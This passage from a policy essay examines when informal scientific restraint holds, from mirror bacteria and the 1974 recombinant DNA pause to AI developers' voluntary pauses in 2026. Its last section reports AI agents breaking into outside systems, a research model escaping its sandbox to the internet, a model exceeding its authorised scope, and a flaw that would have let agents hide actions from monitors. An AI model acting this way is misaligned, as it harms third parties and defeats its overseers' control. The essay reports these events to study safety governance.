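A mirror cell might be hard to stop, because immune systems and the microbes that prey on bacteria often recognise molecules by their shape and so might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) pointed out that a letter in *Science* had raised this concern as early as 1992 and urged anyone planning to make mirror life to consider it before starting. For the next three decades, some scientists still treated a mirror cell as a worthwhile long-term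 goal.

In 2024 a working group studied the danger of mirror bacteria in detail. That December, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They urged researchers not to create the bacteria unless convincing evidence showed that they would be safe. The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had worked towards mirror life. Two of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that someone could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years.

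Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun work on a mirror cell. In an essay in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they acknowledged that many breakthroughs in their field had depended on scientists' freedom to follow their curiosity, but still wanted this line of research to stop. This was a sacrifice for them, though a smaller one than giving up something that already worked.

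Funders and international bodies soon responded to the warning. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists held conferences in Paris in June 2025, later in Manchester, and in Singapore on 28 September 2026. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories did not believe anyone was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

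Researchers find it harder to agree on limits for the steps leading to a complete mirror cell. Few people want to ban mirror drugs, which would mean giving up useful medicines. But making mirror enzymes and other components brings a mirror cell closer, even when that isn't the goal. The UN's scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, concluded in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, "increasing the range of actors" who might try. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes one response that leaves useful molecules unrestricted but screens orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and restricts work aimed at making an organism.

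The danger remains uncertain because nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. British science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help the bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. Researchers cannot test the danger directly without making the organism, which the signatories want to prevent.

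By late 2026 the norm had some legal support. The American policy of July 2026 also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though it mentions them only in footnotes. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is appropriate. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American policymakers start on legislation and treaties now because both take a long time. That seems sensible, since a law will be easier to pass before a company or laboratory has invested in a mirror cell.

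### What the limits cost the people who accepted them

| Limit | What those asked to accept it stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy on fission, 1939 | Credit for discoveries and perhaps research money | The French refused, and the plan collapsed within weeks |
| Journal review of fission papers, 1940 | Prompt publication, with credit promised later | Held until wartime government secrecy |
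| 14-day embryo limit | Nothing in practice until about 2016 | Laboratories complied; professional guidance loosened in 2021 |
| Influenza pause, 2012 | About a year of planned experiments | Held for a year, then funding rules took over |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Experiments, but little income for academics | Most researchers held back; start-ups did not |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 onwards | A research goal at least a decade away | No known attempt since the warning |

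The physicists who withheld fission research and the influenza researchers made the clearest immediate sacrifices, but neither group accepted a large loss with no end in sight. The physicists could expect credit later, and they acted during a war that most of them desperately wanted the Allies to win. The virologists initially agreed to pause their work for 60 days, knew that the government might otherwise intervene, and could see funding rules taking shape by the time they resumed.

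The mirror-life signatories asked for a limit that may last much longer, and they did so when few people had much to lose from it. If companies learn to make valuable drugs from increasingly complex mirror components, people will have more to lose by keeping the limit than they did in 2024. The embryologists' professional body relaxed the 14-day limit only five years after laboratories first came close to it, which is a reason for caution about whether the mirror-life limit will last.

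## Which conditions let informal restraint hold?

In the cases so far, people mostly kept to a limit when they gave up little by doing so or only had to wait. A simple model of one person's choice helps explain why. Suppose someone could do a forbidden experiment. G is the private gain they expect from it, C is the burden on their conscience, d is the chance that other people find out, and L is what the person would lose if that happened. The person holds back if G is less than C + d × L.

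The figures below are invented. They compare a scientist who depends on public grants with a firm that has private investors.

| | Academic | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from crossing the line (G) | $200,000 | $50 million |
| Cost to conscience (C) | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of detection (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss if caught (L) | $1 million | $10 million |
| C + d × L | $650,000 | $7 million |
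| Choice | Holds back | Crosses |

The academic would hold back even if she had no conscience, because the likely loss of her grants outweighs the benefit to her career. She would be tempted only if the chance of detection fell below 15%. The firm would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught, because its expected cost would still be only $11 million. If the chance of detection stayed the same, the loss would have to exceed about $82 million to deter it. Closer monitoring can therefore restrain the academic but not the firm, which needs a much heavier penalty or a smaller prize.

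A temporary limit costs less to follow than a permanent one. If a year's delay makes the academic's result worth 10% less to her, and no rival publishes first, waiting costs her $20,000 instead of $200,000, and her conscience alone is enough to hold her back.

The model depends on what people expect to happen, and their expectations may be wrong. He Jiankui seems to have expected publicity to make him famous, so he would have counted being found out as a benefit. The prison sentence he later received could not have deterred him if he didn't expect it.

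### Many actors

Informal restraint also requires everyone able to break the norm to follow it. If each of N actors independently breaks the norm with probability p in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Yearly chance per actor | 10 actors, one year | 200 actors, one year | 10 actors, ten years | 200 actors, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
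| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 10% | 86% |

If 200 actors each have a 1% chance of crossing the line in a given year, at least one of them probably will. To keep the yearly chance of a breach below 10%, each actor's chance could be no more than about 0.05%. The chance of a breach also grows the longer the restraint has to last, which is one reason a seven-month pause is much easier to keep than a permanent limit.

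The formula assumes that actors are independent and alike, but in practice they are neither. One actor's breach may encourage others if it goes unpunished, or deter them if it causes a scandal. An average also hides the few people most likely to break the norm. Cook-Deegan concluded that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals".

### When everyone means well

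Informal restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one believes the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

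In the model, each actor estimates a project's true value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

Rabbits in Australia are one historical example. Many people could have introduced them, but there were virtually none in the wild until 1859, when a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

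Threatening punishment addresses only part of the problem when people act alone because they believe they are doing good. Bostrom and colleagues want each actor to be less willing to act alone when more others could act. In one version of their model, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when their estimate of the project's value is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Actors can also pool their information or leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA pause as an example of a group agreeing to wait for a joint decision.

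*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay in game theory, objects that sensible actors would partly correct the problem themselves. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous result can reason that their choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others have probably seen reasons against publishing, so even someone who favours it should often stay silent.

In the essay's model, 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would be harmful, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If the paper is in fact harmful and everyone follows their own judgement, there is a 99% chance that someone publishes it. That chance falls to about 43% if they all reason strategically and to below 2% if they take a majority vote.

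Experiments suggest that people only partly correct for the problem. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants acted alone too often, but did so less when few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. This is a reason to expect norms to hold better in small fields.

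Real errors may also be less evenly distributed than the model assumes. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists judged their own experiments safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had phoned Berg in 1971, described a "shade" that comes over people's eyes when their own work is at stake. If these observations are right, the scientist with the most to gain from an experiment is also the most likely to underestimate its danger.

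Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a possible malaria drug does little damage because later tests check for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Several cases in the previous sections fit all three categories.

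Acting alone can also be good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" whether people would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. One of Bostrom and colleagues' own examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't.

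A norm may even depend on people willing to leak secrets, as Ellsberg did. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. If each had independently had a 5% chance of going public, the chance that at least one would was 95%. None did, so either each was very unlikely to speak or, more plausibly, they kept quiet for shared reasons, such as the custom of treating a colleague's unfinished work as confidential.

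### Waiting for rivals to wait

Scientists who are willing to hold back may still go ahead if they expect a rival to. Whether a promise to hold back can solve this depends on how much a laboratory gains by being the only one to go ahead. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is for laboratory A.

| What the laboratories do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
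|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A holds back, B crosses | 0, 2 | 0, 5 |
| A crosses, B holds back | 2, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both cross | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the assurance game, a laboratory does best by holding back if its rival does too, and crosses only if it fears the rival will. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory does better by crossing whatever the rival does, so a promise is not enough, even though both would be better off if they both kept it.

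A public letter signed by the leading competitors can solve an assurance game, in which each competitor would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. The recombinant DNA pause looks much like one. The French physicists who refused to keep their uranium results secret in 1939 expected someone else to publish, so reassurance might have changed their minds. But reassurance gets harder as a field grows. If any single rival could get the result first, a laboratory would need about 93% confidence in each of ten rivals, or about 99.7% in each of 200, to have an even chance that all of them would hold back.

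Penalties can solve the prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty of 3 for crossing would reduce a laboratory's payoff from 5 to 2 if it crossed alone, and from 1 to −2 if both crossed. Each laboratory would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival did.

Restraint can also hold when a technology endangers whoever wins the race to develop it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states competing to build superintelligent AI. In the model, a state's best response to its rival depends on whether the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs the expected gain from the race. The biologists of 1974 had a similar but weaker incentive, since an escaped microbe might have infected them first.

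### Eight conditions

The models and the cases together suggest eight conditions that should help a norm hold:

1. A clear line, so that everyone can tell which acts cross it.
2. Few practitioners, who know and depend on one another.
3. Gatekeepers who can refuse the money, materials, patients or publication that the work requires.
4. A private gain that is small, or that people can still collect if they wait.
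5. Breaches that other people can see, preferably before the harm is done.
6. Penalties that hurt the people who are actually tempted.
7. A limited term, or a known way for the restriction to end.
8. A legal backstop.

In the table, + means that a case largely met the condition, ± that it partly did, and – that it hardly did. These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

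| Case | Clear line | Few people | Gatekeepers | Low gain | Visible | Penalties | Way out | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | + | + | ± | + | ± | ± | + | ± | Held |
| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | ± | ± | + | ± | ± | + | + | + | Mostly held, with a few breaches |
| Cloning people | + | – | ± | + | ± | ± | – | ± | No confirmed birth |
| Editing babies, to 2018 | ± | – | ± | ± | – | ± | ± | ± | Broken |
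| Editing babies, since 2018 | ± | – | ± | ± | – | ± | ± | + | No known breach |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | + | + | ± | ± | + | – | – | – | Collapsed |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | + | + | + | + | + | – | ± | ± | Held |
| 14-day embryo limit | + | + | ± | + | ± | ± | – | ± | Held, then guidance loosened |
| Influenza pause, 2012 | + | + | + | + | ± | + | + | + | Held |
| Outdoor geoengineering, scientists | – | + | ± | + | + | ± | – | – | Mostly held |
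| Outdoor geoengineering, Make Sunsets | – | – | – | ± | + | – | – | – | Ignored |
| Mirror bacteria | ± | + | + | + | ± | ± | ± | ± | No known attempt |

A low or postponable gain comes closest to being a necessary condition for informal restraint. The limit held or mostly held in all seven cases with a + in that column. Of the other five, only embryo editing since 2018 has no known breach. This may be partly because He Jiankui already has the distinction of being first, and nobody can yet sell a safe edit.

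Informal restraint holds more easily when people give up little by keeping the rule. Companies, for example, could follow the NIH guidelines and still profit from gene cloning. Grace reports that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations did, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. Matthijs Maas writes in his Verfassungsblog essay that restraint has also been easier for technologies that took many uncertain steps to build and had no profitable uses along the way. Mirror bacteria would also take many uncertain steps to build, but those steps may produce valuable drugs.

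Restraint can fail even when there is little to gain. The start-up Make Sunsets cannot have earned much from its first balloons but launched them anyway. Academic geoengineers faced no clearer rules or stronger laws, yet most held back. Unlike the start-up, they depended on colleagues and universities. This comparison suggests that informal restraint requires someone who can refuse or punish the person who is tempted, unless that person's conscience is enough.

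An attempt to keep fission research secret held in 1940, a year after an earlier one failed. It worked without penalties for authors, partly because journal editors acted as gatekeepers and partly because the war was worsening.

The recombinant DNA pause doesn't fit this conclusion well because, as Grace notes, nobody enforced it. It probably held mainly because biologists worried about the danger and trusted their rivals to wait. Gatekeepers seem to matter less when everyone involved has agreed to a short delay.

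Gatekeepers also need some independence. Cook-Deegan observes that a university's own ethics board can find it hard to review a star researcher who brings in money and publicity. A national committee can call on the best experts and worry less about local consequences.

Detecting breaches helps a norm hold only if someone acts on them in time. He Jiankui's experiment became public only after two children had been born. When breaches are hard to detect, a norm can also look stronger than it is, because the table records only known breaches.

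People in a small field can trust one another more easily, but the field can also lose a norm quickly. Korzekwa (2023) notes in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that small scientific communities follow their most prestigious members. One respected editor broke the geoengineering taboo, and one group's refusal ended fission secrecy in 1939.

The cases do not show that the other three conditions are necessary. Geoengineering research stayed taboo for about three decades with no precise line, no end date and no law against it. The norm against cloning people and the 14-day limit had no end date either. A clear line mainly makes violations harder to excuse, and a way out reduces what people give up. Law probably matters more as the gain from breaking the norm grows. Colleagues could never impose the $82 million loss needed to deter the firm in the first example,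 but a court or a regulator might.

### How other lists compare

Three authors have drawn similar lessons from different evidence. Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers thought had mattered at Asilomar. Cook-Deegan drew on American disputes over fetal research, recombinant DNA and gene therapy. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles shared by arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries.

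| Condition | Grace | Cook-Deegan | Ostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Not listed | Unclear procedures led to a breach | Clear boundaries for the resource and its users |
| Few practitioners | A small field | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gatekeepers | Cooperative funders | National review of difficult proposals | Not listed |
| Low or postponable gain | Little commercial involvement at first | A pause is easier to accept than a permanent limit | Costs in proportion to benefits |
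| Visible breaches | Not listed | Rumours and reporters exposed breaches | Monitors who answer to the users |
| Penalties | Not listed | Damage to reputation | Mild penalties first, heavier ones for repeat offenders |
| Way out | Not listed | Rules that a committee can revise | Users can change the rules |
| Legal backstop | Fear of lawsuits and legislation | Fear of legislation | The state lets users make their own rules |

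All three consider the burden of compliance important and see some role for the state. Most of Grace's remaining factors concern how scientists reached an agreement rather than how they kept it. These factors include an earlier conference, the presence of reporters, the activism of the period and *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe. Berg also thought it helped that the conference programme covered new science as well as risks, because that kept people interested.

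In her account, companies had little involvement when the scientists agreed to limits, which probably made agreement easier. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a similar voluntary consensus would be harder to reach now because competition and commercial pressure are greater.

Ostrom's work suggests a ninth condition, that the people who must follow a rule should help make it. Users of shared resources who had shaped their own rules had reason to think them fair and to report anyone who broke them. The recombinant DNA pause fits this condition well because the signers were restraining themselves. He Jiankui had no part in drafting the statements on embryo editing, though he claimed to accept them.

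People who don't share a norm's purpose are likely to follow its wording and use whatever gaps it leaves. Cook-Deegan's comparison of two American restrictions supports this. Biologists respected the recombinant DNA rules at first because they shared the concern behind them, and experiments could show whether the danger was real. Many researchers never accepted the moral case against fetal research, but they respected the federal funding ban out of deference to Congress and probably some fear for their other grants. The research continued with private money.

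He also quotes LeRoy Walters on why the NIH's committee could stand up to the best-known experts in a fashionable field. It met in public, included people from law, ethics and consumer advocacy as well as science, rotated its members, avoided appointing applicants' direct competitors and often revised its questions. These features make a way out of the restraint credible because researchers can see who will decide and on what grounds.

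In the communities Ostrom studied, a farmer who takes too much water once does limited damage, and the neighbours can respond with a small fine and watch more closely. Her evidence therefore concerns rules that can withstand occasional cheating, which some of the limits on science cannot.

### When one breach is too many

A norm can survive a breach and still fail in its purpose if the harm spreads widely. After He Jiankui's experiment, scientists restated their opposition to gene-edited babies and China made the practice a crime, so the norm arguably became stronger. Three children have to live with the consequences, but the breach did not endanger everyone else. If someone made a mirror bacterium that escaped and spread, the norm against making one would have failed at its only purpose, even if scientists condemned the act just as firmly.

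Suppose 200 laboratories each have a 50% chance of doing a forbidden experiment in a given year, and a norm lowers that chance to 1%. The expected number of breaches per year falls from 100 to 2. If each breach does separate and limited harm, the norm prevents 98% of the harm. But if any single breach would start a pandemic, the norm only lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic from near certainty to 87%.

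Korzekwa points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power plants about twice as bad as one. If a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, as he thinks may be true of AI, norms and regulation that together were as effective as those that restrained nuclear power would not be enough.

How much harm a breach could do also affects which conditions matter most. When the harm is limited, punishing a breach afterwards can still discourage the next person. But a potentially catastrophic breach has to be prevented, so control over materials and early warning from colleagues become much more valuable than punishment.

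### How much twelve cases can show

The table is weak evidence about which conditions cause a norm to hold. Eight conditions with three possible ratings each give 6,561 combinations, and the table contains twelve. The cases are also not independent, since the influenza researchers partly copied the recombinant DNA pause and some people took part in more than one debate.

Knowing the outcome also affects the ratings, because a rater can easily assume that the temptation was strong if someone gave in to it and weak if nobody did. That would make low gain appear linked to restraint even if the two were unrelated. Comparing similar cases, such as fission secrecy in 1939 and 1940, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

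Most of the cases are well known because scientists argued about them in public, so the sample may miss quiet successes as well as agreements that failed before anyone heard of them. Grace cautions that Asilomar adds only one data point to general questions about social pressure. Baskin and colleagues say the openness of the scientists involved has never been replicated, which would make Asilomar, the best-documented case, an unusual one.

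A clean record over a short period is weak evidence that restraint will last. Suppose 100 laboratories could have broken the seven-month recombinant DNA pause, and any breach would have come to light. If each laboratory had a 5% chance of breaking the pause in a full year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no breach in those seven months. The clean record therefore doesn't rule out a rate that would make a breach almost certain within a few years.

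A fairer test would rate the conditions before anyone knows the outcome. This is possible with mirror bacteria, since nobody can make one yet. If low private gain matters as much as these cases suggest, the norm should weaken as companies begin to earn money from mirror enzymes and other components. If the norm stays just as strong even then, this section probably overstates the importance of private gain.

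## How have AI developers' own limits fared?

AI developers have promised to limit their own work since at least 2017. Their early promises required them to give up little, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that train the most capable models, halted some of the training that keeps them ahead of their rivals. As of early December 2026, no two developers were known to have agreed to stop together.

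### Principles, a withheld model and an open letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants drew up 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. The principles included strict control of systems that could improve or copy themselves, and cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thousands of people endorsed the list, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. None of them had to give up a particular project, and nobody was assigned to check what they did afterwards. The wording was so general that a breach would have been hard to prove.

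OpenAI set itself a more definite limit in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages, and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could check whether OpenAI was keeping to this limit by seeing whether the full model was available to download. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since it was not selling GPT-2. In August, two graduate students announced that they had built a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's caution had gained only a few months.

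Several people who worked on GPT-2 later founded Anthropic. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, treats their worry about GPT-2 as a reason to doubt their newer worries, since the model now seems "quaint, not dangerous". That is a little unfair, because releasing a model in stages lets a developer find out whether it is dangerous without giving up much. But GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence that a company would withhold something profitable.

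In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited human cloning and germline modification as precedents. It asked that the pause include every key actor and be verifiable by outsiders, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused. *What's Happening Now*, an unsigned web commentary, finds that the letter brought "essentially no change in the pace of frontier development". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5, but he was describing its plans, not agreeing to the letter.

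The difference from 1974 is largely due to who signed. Several of the biologists who called for the recombinant DNA pause wanted to do the experiments themselves. Most of the 2023 signers had no training run to stop, and one of them, Elon Musk, was setting up his own AI company.

### Pauses that depend on a threshold

Later in 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks, which replace a pause of fixed length with a conditional one. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decides in advance what would show that a model has it. The developer also promises not to go further with a model that crosses this threshold until certain safeguards are ready. The promise therefore requires a pause only if the safeguards are not ready in time.

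OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a model with "High" capability, which could strengthen existing routes to severe harm. It also needs safeguards while developing a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, so a Critical rating can stop training as well as delay a release.

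At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, so they had not agreed on a common point at which to stop.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a company follows its published framework. The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the safeguards and can revise the document. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly announces the change.

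Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, released in February 2026. According to the news outlets Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

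Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this argument with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival continues, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. However, every developer can believe that it is the careful one, just as biologists in the 1970s tended to trust their own experiments more than other people's.

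Transformer's headline, "The end of voluntary pauses", was harsh but largely fair. A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because a company is then most tempted to carry on, and the new policy excused Anthropic from pausing in that situation. In its favour, Anthropic changed the policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

### A letter from the employees

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Scientific American reports that the company planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. It also reports that sceptics suspected a business strategy, since Anthropic was still racing to build the systems it warned about.

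The next month, employees of the frontier companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

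AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. The employees who signed the statement did not promise to do this, and they did not have to stop any work, so outsiders had nothing to check. But unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, they worked for the companies that would have to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. If each company would hold back only if the others did, knowing that their staff share the same worry is a first step, though companies cannot infer from it what the others will do.

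### Five times a company stopped on its own

The pauses that followed affected different stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, often by running code and using software tools, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers try to confine this activity to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems.

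| Company and date | What it stopped or postponed | Events or reasons behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | RL training of its latest models intended for release | A break-in by its agents, and signs of critical hacking ability in a new model | Ended after two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside tests of hacking ability and higher-risk RL environments | Break-ins by its models during earlier tests | Lasted several weeks |
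| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model's escape to the internet | Ended on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests | Release shelved |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | A decision to require better security and alignment | Due to last until January 2027 or later |

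OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which a large number of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds a second cause, preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The pause is therefore a partial example of a framework working as intended, though the break-in alone might have been enough to stop the training.

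The new security requirements caused "significant costs and delays" to research, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The practice of making these short stoppages could outlast the August pause because it is part of the routine.

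OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, but began releasing it to selected customers two days later, restricting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This was consistent with the framework, which allows a developer to continue once it judges its safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In an August post on alignment and security, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

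OpenAI paused model training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, got out of sandboxes and reached the live internet. The company repaired the faults before it resumed training.

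Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so a rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long.

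Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Just as researchers could see whether GPT-2 was available, customers can see whether a company is selling a model, but they cannot see whether the company is using it internally to build the next one. OpenAI presumably gave up some income by shelving the release, but it had already built the model.

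### Anthropic's winter delay

Anthropic's delay, which began in November, is the clearest case of a company slowing down without a new accident. The company put off pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its next model's alignment and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, disclosed the delay on 30 November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" and wrote that no security incident had prompted it.

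UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would recover some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if, by January, it was dissatisfied with its progress on security.

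Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that it delayed anything. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. A reply suggested that an employee would expose a fake pause. The best evidence that the delay was real comes from a sceptical blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, which points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The blogger therefore believes that Anthropic postponed something, but notes that only the company knows the original date and that it released new models in September and November as usual.

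Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic risked about half of it. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues while pretraining is delayed. These estimates come from an uncertain model, and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, favours a much longer slowdown. Still, he and Amodei can both be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely slowing the field.

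### Agreement in words

The developers came closest to a common position on 12 September. That day, Amodei published the first part of his essay, which proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and seek global cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

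The promise about evaluators was specific enough for others to test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but finds that they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, after three months the companies had only partly kept their most concrete joint commitment from September.

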